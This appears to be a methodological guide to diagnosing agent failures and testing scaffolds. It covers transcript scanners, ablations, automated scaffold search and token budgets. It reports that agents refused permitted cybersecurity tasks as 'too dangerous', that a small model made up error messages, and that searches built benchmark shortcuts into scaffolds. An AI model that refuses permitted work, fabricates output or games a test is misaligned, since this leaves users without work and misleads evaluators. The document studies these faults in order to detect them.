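| Tradeoff | Find a fix that is not too specific to these tasks, or decide to treat the failure as spurious | Leave any that remain, unless the decision was to treat them as spurious |

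The evaluator keeps working on the development set until they have fixed every spurious failure and addressed all the major types of other failures. If new types keep appearing, the evaluator may stop after addressing the five most important causes. METR also asks for a written account of every failed test run so that a third party can check how it was classified.

Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate the agent's success rate, because the run might still have failed later for another reason. Suppose a software crash ended a pipeline run just after the agent had found the faulty stage. Only 4 of the 17 runs that got this far went on to finish, so counting the crashed run as a success would be wrong about three times out of four. Fixing the crash and rerunning the task is safer.

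METR said in 2024 that it had not confirmed experimentally that these types of failure form natural clusters or behave as it expected. Later work supports part of the scheme by showing that spurious failures exist and can distort results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where a small repair made a large difference. In one, researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% by installing missing software packages. In another, a scoring bug had led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

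It is less clear that evaluators can tell from a transcript which failures will be easy to fix. To test this, someone would have to classify a set of failures, try to fix all of them, and see whether the classes predicted which fixes worked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) adopts METR's term "spurious failure" as one possible definition of an issue worth recording. But the institute acknowledges that its data do not show which issues could be fixed with different prompts or a different scaffold.

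### Supplying the missing step by hand

An evaluator can test a diagnosis by giving the agent what it seemed to lack and seeing whether the run then finishes. The evaluator restores the machine and the conversation to their state just before the weak step, adds the missing piece, and lets the agent do everything else alone.

For the pipeline, the evaluator could take the 12 runs that never traced the cause and resume each from the moment when the agent found the faulty stage, with the lost log back in the conversation. The evaluator should also resume the same runs with nothing added, because some will succeed on a second attempt by luck. Suppose the results are:

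| Resumed with | Trace the cause | Pass all the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| The log restored | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Restoring the log makes a large difference, which supports the diagnosis. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison of transcripts, because the runs that lost the log there were also longer and might have been going badly for other reasons. Kirgis and colleagues warn against making causal claims from transcripts alone for this reason. The check also gives a better estimate of the completion rate for the later steps. Of the 10 runs that traced the cause with help, 7 finished, so the evaluator might replace the combined rate of 80% for the last two steps with 70%. This would lower the predicted completion rate from 61% to about 54%.

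The amount of information the evaluator supplies affects what the check can show. If the evaluator restores the whole log, the agent still has to find one warning among perhaps thousands of lines. If the evaluator pastes in only the warning, the agent no longer has to search. If the evaluator states the cause, the check tests only whether the agent can write the fix. Trying all three can be useful, starting with the least help. If the agent fails even after being told the cause, better memory alone will not fix the failure.

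Researchers have automated versions of this check. *DoVer* (2025), which debugs systems of several agents, uses a hypothesis about which step failed to edit that step. It keeps everything before the edit, replays the run from there, and compares the result with the original. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a stricter test to score AI judges. A judge names one step and a different action to take there, but cannot send the agent any instructions. The software resets the environment, carries out the new action and lets the agent continue. The judge's score is the share of several such replays in which the agent completes the task.

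Restoring an earlier state is sometimes impossible. When Shen and colleagues re-executed the commands from recorded runs, they could reproduce only 70 of 94, because the others printed values that changed each time. Evaluators who expect to resume runs can save copies of the machine's state during each run.

### Scanning large numbers of transcripts

An evaluator can read 20 runs but not the thousands that a large evaluation produces. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. All the models ran in a ReAct scaffold with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The researchers first looked for problems by reading a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. They then counted messages and tool calls, searched for keywords and used a language model to find out how common those problems were.

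The simplest of these methods found the most serious fault. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some form of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted these refusals as answers, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate therefore could not show whether it could solve a large share of the tasks.

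The scaffold expected a tool call in every message, but fewer than three-quarters of the messages from models B1, B2 and B3 included one. On unsolved tasks, these models wrote that the task was impossible or asked a non-existent user for help in 20–60% of their messages.

To find these statements, the researchers used GPT-4.1 as a scanner, a program that looks for a particular pattern in transcripts. It checked one message at a time for a given statement or an equivalent, which was more reliable than giving it whole transcripts. Scanning 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30.

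The counting method affected the results. The scanner rarely flagged messages from B5, one of the two newest models, but a keyword search found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. The scanner results covered far fewer tasks. They also measured the share of messages, which one refusal among several hundred barely changes, even if it ends the agent's useful work. All nine models came out between February 2024 and May 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

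*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends a general procedure, which is to define the purpose of the analysis, organise the transcripts, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it and only then use the results. The paper is by researchers from the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and other organisations.

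Researchers read transcripts before using a scanner because "why did the agent fail?" is too vague a question to scan for. After reading, they might ask whether missing tools caused the failures and search for the error message "command not found". Dubois and colleagues suggest reading transcripts from tasks with mixed results, runs that nearly reached a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Unusually short successful runs are also worth reading, since the agent may have cheated.

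The researchers' worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, with ten runs of each task. Scores were lower than expected, and reading the transcripts showed that agents sometimes refused steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently, so the researchers wrote a scanner that sorted whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to attempt the task. They advise making a scanner explain its decision before giving it and cite the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

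Transcripts can also show that the fault lies outside the agent. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, where an agent must serve a simulated customer while following an airline's policy. They looked first at tasks that almost no model solved and tasks on which stronger models did relatively worse. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared failed runs with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Excluding these raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

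Most of the increase is the arithmetic result of removing the flawed tasks. The two averages imply that models solved those tasks five times out of five only 1.6% of the time, so removing them was bound to nearly double the score. Kirgis and colleagues describe the increase as capability that the original benchmark had hidden. The corrected figure is a fairer measure, but the models did no better on any remaining task.

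### Checking a scanner against human labels

The International Network advises validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. For a transcript scanner, people label some of the transcripts without seeing its answers, and the evaluator compares the two sets of labels. Precision is the share of the scanner's flags that people agree with. Recall is the share of the cases people found that the scanner also flagged. The F1 score combines them:

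$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals in 400 samples, and 99.0% accuracy across the four categories. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one of the researchers supplied the labels. While reviewing the results, the team broadened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that give up and call the task unsolvable, then tested the revised scanner against the same validation set. Scores tend to be too high when the validation set has helped to shape the scanner, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend using transcripts that were not used in the revision.

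On their harder question, whether a task was flawed, the AI judges did much less well:

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

Judges like these miss little, so they can narrow down what people have to read. But an evaluator who used their flags as the final count would overstate the number of flawed tasks by about a third.

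Evaluators often check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, because a random sample may contain few flagged ones. They then have to correct the recall for having sampled the two groups at different rates. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts and a person reads 50 from each group. The person agrees with 45 of the 50 flags and finds 2 missed cases among the 50 unflagged transcripts. Recall in the sample is 45 out of 47, or 96%. Scaled up to all 1,000 transcripts, the scanner has found about 90 cases and missed about 36, so its recall is about 71%.

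People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any scanner can match them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, gives the formula as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ the share expected by chance. Another team, from Amazon, had checked the same 50 airline tasks by hand and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them. Each team flagged about half the tasks, so chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is $(0.82 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64$. For GPT-5 and the Kirgis team it is 0.44.

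Kappa can be misleading for rare behaviour. If two people each flag 2 of 100 transcripts but never the same one, they agree on 96% of them, but kappa is just below zero because chance would produce slightly more agreement. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, one AI judge had a kappa of 0.85 on a common kind of violation and about zero on two rare ones. Evaluators should report the raw counts as well.

Agreement is harder to reach when people have to choose among many types of failure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) presents a taxonomy of research-agent failures that experts developed by reading transcripts. Three experts labelled a sample of 50 from a collection of 800 and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round. They agreed more readily about failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the written report, than about failures of reflection or judgement. In *Why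 Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), initial agreement was only about 0.3–0.4, largely because of ambiguous cases on the boundary between types.

High agreement can also come from the labelling procedure. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people reviewed and finalised them. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but both people started from the same draft, which may have made their labels more similar.

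An evaluator who only needs to decide what to build can often use a much simpler label. For the pipeline, it is enough to record whether the log was still in the conversation when the agent began looking for a cause. Once someone has marked that point in each run, ordinary software can check whether the scaffold's request to the model included the log.

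## Building a scaffold for a diagnosed weakness

When the evaluator restored the lost log by hand, the agent could trace the cause in 10 of 12 failed pipeline runs. But the evaluator knew which log mattered and when the agent would need it. A scaffold has to provide the same help without that knowledge, through a component that works on every task.

### Components for common weaknesses

Summarising old messages instead of dropping them takes one extra model call each time, and the model has to predict what will matter later. In the pipeline task, a summary written before anyone suspected the dates would probably leave out the warning. Saving full outputs to files avoids that loss, but the agent has to decide to open them. A notes file works if the agent recognises something important when it first sees it. The scaffold copies the notes into every later request, so they remain after the original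 messages are dropped.

A search tool depends on good queries. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared two scaffolds, both using the same search engine, for a small model that answers questions by searching twice. One question concerned the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold's second search restated the question, and in 128 runs it never retrieved the passage about the producer, George Litto. The revised scaffold's second search looked for what the first had identified. It retrieved the passage in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122.

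If an agent submits work without checking it, the scaffold can intercept the submission, run a test and return any error. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for small models on a home computer that does this. Before accepting a submission, it checks whether the agent has done any work, whether the tests in the working directory pass and whether the agent's summary matches the files. When Wang and Huang added a reminder to verify the work to the prompt of every scaffold they compared, the other scaffolds still did not catch up with Mingbird. One hazard is that the required test may be the same one used for scoring. This was true of two tasks in their main comparison, so the agent could learn whether it would pass before it submitted.

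When a model fails because its tools are clumsy, the scaffold should give it a better interface. Guo and colleagues credit this idea to SWE-agent, which substantially improved an unchanged model's results on SWE-bench by redesigning how the model worked with the computer. But removing errors does not always raise the score. Small models often type Unix commands into a Windows command line, so Mingbird gives them the name of the system they are on and a list of equivalent commands. On two test tasks, this reduced invalid commands from 1.00 to 0.33 per run but did not detectably raise the score, because the model usually recovered after its first error anyway. With six runs per version, the test could have missed a moderate gain.

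An agent may stop early because it has no information about how much of its budget is left. METR added messages stating how many tokens remained when it tested models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. Such messages cannot help an agent that never starts the task. With the smallest model in Wang and Huang's comparison, 53 of 54 runs in the three rival scaffolds stopped within two minutes, although the budget was at least 90 minutes. In one of those scaffolds, 21 of 72 runs across all the models never used a tool.

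Changing the prompt usually takes less work than writing new code. In its checklist, the AI Security Institute tells evaluators to fix egregious failures and to try every prompt technique that might help.

### Four control loops

All of these components fit into the ReAct loop from the capture-the-flag example:

```
history = [task]
until the budget runs out:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply is a submission: stop
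    result = run(reply.action)
    add reply and result to history
```

If the agent has the information it needs but often chooses a poor action, the evaluator can change the loop itself. METR's Triframe scaffold considers several actions before it carries one out:

```
until the budget runs out:
    advice     = advisor(history)
    candidates = several actors(history, advice), in parallel
    ratings    = several raters(history, candidates), in parallel
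    carry out the highest-rated candidate
    add the action and its result to history
```

The advisor, actors and raters are separate calls to a language model with different instructions. The advisor suggests a strategy, each actor proposes an action, and each rater compares all the proposals.

A planner-executor scaffold is meant for agents that lose track of a long task. One call divides the task into steps, and a ReAct loop works on each step:

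```
plan = planner(task)
while steps remain:
    result = executor(next step, notes)
    add result to notes
    if result shows that the plan is wrong:
        plan = planner(task, notes)
```

The last two lines matter because agents can stick to bad plans. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan, found only at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests the model may avoid unchecking items it has already ticked off.

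The fourth loop replaces Triframe's raters with a reward model, which developers train on examples of better and worse outputs to predict a score:

```
until the budget runs out:
    candidates = K replies from model(history)
    best = the candidate with the highest reward_model score
    carry out best and add its result to history
```

The same method can choose among complete runs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, write this as

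$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k \le K} J(y_k)$$

where $y_1, \ldots, y_K$ are the runs and $J$ is the judge's score. In their experiments the agent judged its own runs, and a trained reward model would take the place of $J$. Training one requires labelled examples, which must not come from the test tasks.

For a run of 40 actions, the loops might cost:

| Loop | Invented settings | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
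| ReAct | – | 40 |
| Planner-executor | One plan, revised once | 42 |
| Triframe | Three actors, two raters | 240 |
| Reward model | Four candidates per action | 160, plus 160 scorings |

Each call also rereads the conversation, so a fixed token budget allows fewer actions. At six calls per action, Triframe can take about a sixth as many actions as ReAct if the conversation stays the same length, or about 40% as many if it grows steadily. This could hurt an agent that was already running out of budget.

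The benefit depends on the rater. Suppose each candidate action has a chance $q$ of being good, and when exactly one of two candidates is good, the rater picks it with probability $a$. If the candidates are independent, the chance of carrying out a good action is

$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)a$$

With $q = 0.3$, a rater that guesses at random leaves the chance at 30%. One that is right 80% of the time raises it to 43%, and a perfect one raises it to 51%. Real raters can fall well short of perfect. Wang and colleagues ran each of three models five times on every task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Letting the models choose among their own runs raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while using the tasks' own tests to choose raised it to 82.0%.

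Candidates from the same model are not independent, because they often share a mistake. In the pipeline task, every actor and rater would lack the log, and most actors would probably suggest loosening the filter. Triframe is therefore a poor match for this weakness, even if it improves the score on other tasks.

### A scaffold for the pipeline agent

The pipeline agent can keep its ReAct loop and gain three components:

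- The scaffold saves the full output of every command in a numbered log file, leaving the file's name and last few lines in the conversation.
- A search tool finds a word or phrase in all the saved logs and returns the matching lines.
- The agent can write to a notes file, which the scaffold includes in every request.

Suppose the agent runs the pipeline and the scaffold saves the log. Two hundred messages later, the agent finds that the filter is discarding records from one shop. With no instruction from the scaffold to look for dates, it searches the logs for the shop's name, finds the warning about the guessed date format and adds it to its notes.

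Before running the new scaffold, the evaluator writes down which milestone should improve:

| Milestone | Baseline rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the wrong total | 95% | About the same |
| Find the stage where records disappear | 89% | About the same |
| Trace the cause | 29% | Much higher, up to about 88% |
| Write a fix and pass all the tests | 80% | About 70% |

Of the 17 runs, five traced the cause unaided and ten did so with the restored log, which gives the 88%. The new scaffold may do less well, because the agent now has to find the warning itself. The 70% for the last milestone comes from the resumed runs.

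If the agent regularly read the warning in time and still traced the cause in only about 29% of runs, the missing log was not the main obstacle and the diagnosis was wrong. If the agent never searched the logs, the diagnosis would remain untested, because the agent would still not have seen the missing information. If the final score rose while the tracing rate stayed at 29%, the scaffold helped in some other way, perhaps by leaving more room for writing the fix.

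The evaluator should calculate the tracing rate over all the runs that find the faulty stage. Looking only at runs where the agent read the warning could be misleading, because those runs may already have been going well. It also helps to decide in advance how small an improvement would count against the diagnosis, since otherwise almost any increase can look like support.

### Removing one component at a time

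If the new scaffold works, the evaluator still does not know which components helped. An ablation removes one component, leaves the rest in place and runs the tasks again. Suppose the results for the pipeline are:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All three components | 50% |
| Without saved logs | 24% |
| Without the search tool | 47% |
| Without the notes file | 46% |
| Without the search tool or the notes file | 32% |
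| Baseline | 20% |

Removing the saved logs costs 26 points, partly because the search tool then has nothing to search. Removing the search tool costs only 3 points, since the agent can open the log files itself and keep what it finds in its notes. Removing the notes file costs 4, because the agent can repeat a search. An evaluator might conclude that neither is worth keeping and expect to lose 7 points without them. The actual loss is 18. The two components interact, and the size of the interaction is

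$$18 - 3 - 4 = 11 \text{ points}$$

Testing every combination would reveal all such interactions, but three components already have eight combinations, and Mingbird's 18 mechanisms have 262,144. Detecting small effects also takes many runs. When success rates are near 50%, a difference of three percentage points between two versions is statistically significant only with about 2,100 runs of each.

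Wang and Huang therefore removed components in groups. They ran a model of about two billion parameters three times on each of 18 tasks with each version of the scaffold. The average score was 0.861 with the full scaffold, 0.755 without four of the checks on submissions, and 0.710 without those checks or a reminder about unfinished to-do items. The checks and the reminder together raised the score by 0.152, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.064 to 0.246. The reminder's share of that gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models may check more of their own work, so they might gain less.

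An ablation also has to remove what the evaluator thinks it removes. Mingbird had a switch that was supposed to turn off its protection against repeated actions, but Wang and Huang found that the switch disabled only one branch and left several others running. Anyone who used it for an ablation would have underestimated how much the whole mechanism helped.

In another experiment, a faulty safety filter hid the behaviour Wang and Huang wanted to study. They were testing a guard that stops an agent from reading a huge file piece by piece, and the score was 0.167 with or without it. The filter rejected any Python program containing the word "format", because that word can also mean erasing a disk, so the agents could not write scripts to process the file. After the researchers repaired the filter, the score was 0.67 without the guard and 0.33 with it, but the difference was chance variation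 because the guard had not acted in any run. Before interpreting an ablation, an evaluator should check in the transcripts that the component acted.

### Fixes that work on only one benchmark

Saving logs should help on any task with long outputs. A scaffold that kept every line containing "date format" in the conversation might do better on the pipeline, but it would be useless almost everywhere else. A good test for a proposed fix is whether someone who had never seen these tasks would have a reason to include it.

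*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) looked for such narrow fixes in scaffolds written by automated search programs. One benchmark, LiveMath, has multiple-choice questions on advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option was a stock sentence stating that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was always correct. All three search programs tested found this pattern and built it into their scaffolds. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, one scaffold grew to 503 lines and solved every search task without calling the language model. Its code listed the likely places for 47 kinds of object.

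New questions from the same benchmark may not expose a shortcut. The stock sentence was also an answer option in LiveMath's held-out questions, which the search programs did not use. With one of the new scaffolds, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 questions that included it, but only 22 of the other 71.

Ding and colleagues measured the effect of shortcuts with an ablation, in which they disabled the shortcuts they found and reran the scaffold. Across 21 cases with a significant gain on the search tasks, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average. Giving the old scaffold more computation could produce another 14%. The average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since 13 of the 21 cases used LiveMath or ALFWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, they found shortcuts in only one of five cases. But in two of the other four, the new scaffold did worse than the old one on held-out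 tasks, so a gain can fail to carry over even when no one finds a shortcut.

A generally sensible fix can also do harm. To save context, Mingbird shows a small model only the last 2,500 characters of a command's output, along with advice to send long outputs to a file. Wang and Huang tested this on two tasks where the important lines came earlier in the output, with three runs per version. On one task, the model followed the advice and searched the file, and the average score rose from 0.48 to 0.62. On the other, which required three error messages from a log, the model ignored the advice and made up three plausible messages, and the score fell from 1.00 to 0.35.

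Extra tools can cause similar problems. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents as their scaffolds gain tools, written skills and helper agents, and reports "harness-induced forgetting", in which these additions make an agent worse at things it could already do. An evaluator who adds a search tool for the pipeline should therefore also run the new scaffold on tasks the agent already solves.

### Automated scaffold search

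A language model can also write and test the scaffolds. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, gave this field its name, often shortened to ADAS. Their search works as follows:

1. An archive starts with known scaffolds, such as one in which several copies of a model debate.
2. GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new scaffold and writes the code for it. It then reviews the design twice to make sure it is new.
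3. GPT-3.5 attempts a set of validation tasks in that scaffold. If the code crashes, GPT-4 can try to repair it up to five times.
4. The scaffold and its score go into the archive, and the search returns to step 2.

After 30 rounds on mathematics questions, the best scaffold let GPT-3.5 answer 53.4% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 39.0% for the best human design. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 34.6% and 31.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the scientific knowledge it needed, which a scaffold of this kind cannot supply.

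Hu and colleagues also tested the three best mathematics scaffolds on other tasks. On a second set of mathematics questions, the best one scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best human design. On a general-knowledge test, two of the three did slightly worse than the best human design. In a separate search on visual puzzles, the best scaffold for GPT-3.5 was not the best for stronger models, which did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. One of the puzzle scaffolds raised Claude Sonnet's score to 48.3%, compared with 39.3% for the best human design. The puzzle results are probably somewhat too favourable, because Hu and colleagues chose those scaffolds by their test scores.

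The search required many attempts. Testing 25 puzzle scaffolds five times each on 20 validation questions takes 2,500 attempts, and a single attempt can include many model calls. The tasks were short questions, which take much less compute to run than agent tasks.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to design scaffolds. Claude Code can open the code, scores and transcripts of every earlier scaffold, identify what went wrong and write new versions. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, so Claude Code has to choose which files to read.

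For a text-classification task, the search tested 40 scaffolds. The chosen one scored 48.6% on held-out examples, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed alternative. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the same alternative. Another search, for olympiad mathematics, tested 109 scaffolds on a set of 250 problems, or about 27,000 attempts if each scaffold tried every problem once. It produced a scaffold that finds similar solved problems for the model to use. Lee and colleagues chose this scaffold using one model, then tested it with that model and four others on 200 new problems. It helped all five, with an average gain of 4.7 percentage points over no retrieval, but only 1.3 points over an ordinary keyword search. For command-line tasks, Lee and colleagues searched and reported results on the same 89 tasks, so that score is not a held-out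 result.

Transcripts seem to have helped the search. On the classification tasks used for the search, the best scaffold scored 56.7% when Claude Code could read full transcripts and 41.3% when it saw only code and scores. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), however, models that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less on all four tasks. This is only a correlation, and short summaries of each failure may have been enough for those tasks.

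Other tests of transfer have been less encouraging. Wang and colleagues ran a different search program on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used 10 more to choose the best scaffold, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score of three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. However, the search ran for only five rounds, and a test on 34 tasks could miss a gain of several points. They also suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that the models can solve. They found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, but there each game had its own scaffold, which the agent revised as it played.

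Kim and colleagues repeated the Meta-Harness classification search with a smaller model and tested the resulting scaffold on three new datasets. The model's first answers improved slightly on two of them. But when it had 64 attempts at each question, it solved fewer questions on all three than with the simple baseline. *MemoHarness* (2026) also found that transfer was selective, and strongest for scaffolds developed on long tasks that require tools.

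Searching on too few tasks makes a scaffold look better than it is, because the search keeps whichever version scored well by luck. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) cites an experiment by Hu and Tang in which the winning score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the search used 16 tasks, and by far less when it used 256. Adding tasks means more runs in every round, but choosing the tasks well can reduce the number needed. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) concentrates on tasks that separate good scaffolds from bad ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this cut the cost of the search by 67–80% and produced a scaffold about as good as the one from a full search.

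## Comparing performance with and without the added structure

With its three new components, the pipeline agent succeeded in 50% of its runs, up from 20% with the baseline. The evaluator had designed those components by studying failures on the same task, so the 30-point gain is weak evidence about any other task. To learn whether the scaffold helps this model more widely, the evaluator has to run both versions, the two arms of the experiment, on tasks that played no part in the design. The work goes in this order:

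1. Write down the question and choose the baseline.
2. Divide the tasks into a development set and a test set.
3. Adjust both scaffolds on the development set.
4. Freeze both scaffolds, the model version, the token budget and the scoring.
5. Run both scaffolds on every test task.
6. Compare the results task by task.

For the pipeline scaffold, the question might be whether it raises the model's success rate on debugging tasks with long outputs when each run can use up to 5 million tokens. The question should state the token budget because the budget can change the answer. If a run fits in the context window, the baseline never drops a message, so saved logs add little.

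The measured benefit of scaffolding can also depend on the choice of baseline. The pipeline baseline drops old messages, and a sceptic might object that summarising them would have been an easy improvement. The scaffold's gain could shrink or vanish against a baseline that summarises. Adding that baseline as a third arm would show whether it does, but would require one more set of runs.

### Splitting the tasks

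The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping sets: an exploratory set of 2–5 tasks to see how the model behaves, a tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks to adjust prompts and settings, and an evaluation set of 20–30% for the final result. The Network calls reporting results on the data used for tuning "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

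The percentages suit a scaffold comparison less well. The Network did not write its guide mainly for agents, and it describes the percentages as a rule of thumb because the absolute size of each set usually matters more. A collection of 100 agent tasks would leave 20 to 30 for the test. That is enough to detect a very large gain but, as the calculation below shows, too few to distinguish a typical gain from noise. An evaluator with so few tasks may do better to develop the scaffold on 30 and keep 70 for the test.

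Related tasks should stay on the same side of the split. If five tasks use the same faulty data pipeline with different shops, a scaffold tuned on three of them will probably do well on the other two. The evaluator can assign whole families at random within each band of difficulty, so that the test set doesn't end up with all the long tasks. Splitting by family still won't reveal a shortcut that is present throughout the benchmark, like the stock sentence Ding and colleagues found in LiveMath.

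A test task becomes a development task once the evaluator changes the scaffold in response to a failure on it. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a possible sign of overfitting, especially if the failures on the two sets look different. In that case, it suggests also testing a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks. If that version does better on the test set, some of the tuning was hurting performance.

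### Equal work on both scaffolds

An evaluator who fixes a spurious failure should apply the fix to both the baseline and the new scaffold, unless the fix is what they are testing. Suppose that while building the log search, the evaluator notices that the command-line tool garbles accented characters, and repairs it only in the new scaffold. Part of the gain attributed to the log search will then have come from the repair.

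Prompts raise a similar problem. If the evaluator tries 30 prompts with the new scaffold and one with the baseline, the best of the 30 has an advantage unrelated to saved logs. The simplest remedy is to give each arm the same number of development runs and hours. A plain ReAct loop has fewer parts to adjust, so its score may stop improving early, and the evaluator can reasonably stop tuning it at that point.

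The International Network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If they keep separate records for the tests with and without scaffolding, a reader can see whether they tested the baseline fairly.

### Equal budgets

An added component usually uses tokens, so the budget should cover everything the agent uses to reach its answer, including summaries, plans, search results and calls to a rater. The budget can exclude a model that only grades the finished work, because that model is part of the scoring.

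Agents with the same token limit may not use the same number of tokens. With a limit of 5 million, the baseline agent might stop after 1 million while the agent with the new scaffold uses all 5 million. Using more tokens may be a real advantage of the new scaffold, but any scaffold that kept the model working might have done as well. Adding a reminder to the baseline that it has tokens left would help distinguish these explanations.

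A larger budget can help considerably. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a security company. (Inference scaling is the improvement from letting a model use more computation while it works.) Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's scaffold condensed old messages to fit the context window.

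Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it cannot separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

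AISI illustrates why this matters with made-up rates for a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, a scaffold that used 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline would score about 8 points higher even if it used them no more effectively.

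The gains vary a great deal between kinds of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, with one ReAct-style scaffold and five runs per task in each condition. The last column below divides their average gains by the number of doublings:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
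|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose more per doubling of the budget than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. TerminalBench's overall gain looks small because its budget grew so little. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gains there differed widely between models.

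Which arm does better can therefore depend on the token budget. A planner might use 300,000 tokens before the agent does anything useful, so it would lose to ReAct at a limit of half a million and perhaps win at 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues plot the success rate across a range of budgets. For each run, they record how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its final score. A run that succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at 2 million and a success at 4 million, so one set of long runs gives the success rate at every smaller budget. This only works if the agent isn't told its limit, because an agent told it has 10 million tokens may plan differently from one told it has 2 million.

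The curve also shows whether the token limit was high enough. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when the slope at the limit is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. All six models were still improving faster than that on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

Low token limits reduce performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up to the March study, found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, and a one-hour task takes millions. On AISI's cyber tasks, one recent model could complete tasks that take a person about 40 minutes with 80% reliability when it had 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 4 hours when it had 50 million. A scaffold that uses many tokens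 would run out first on long tasks, where better memory ought to help most.

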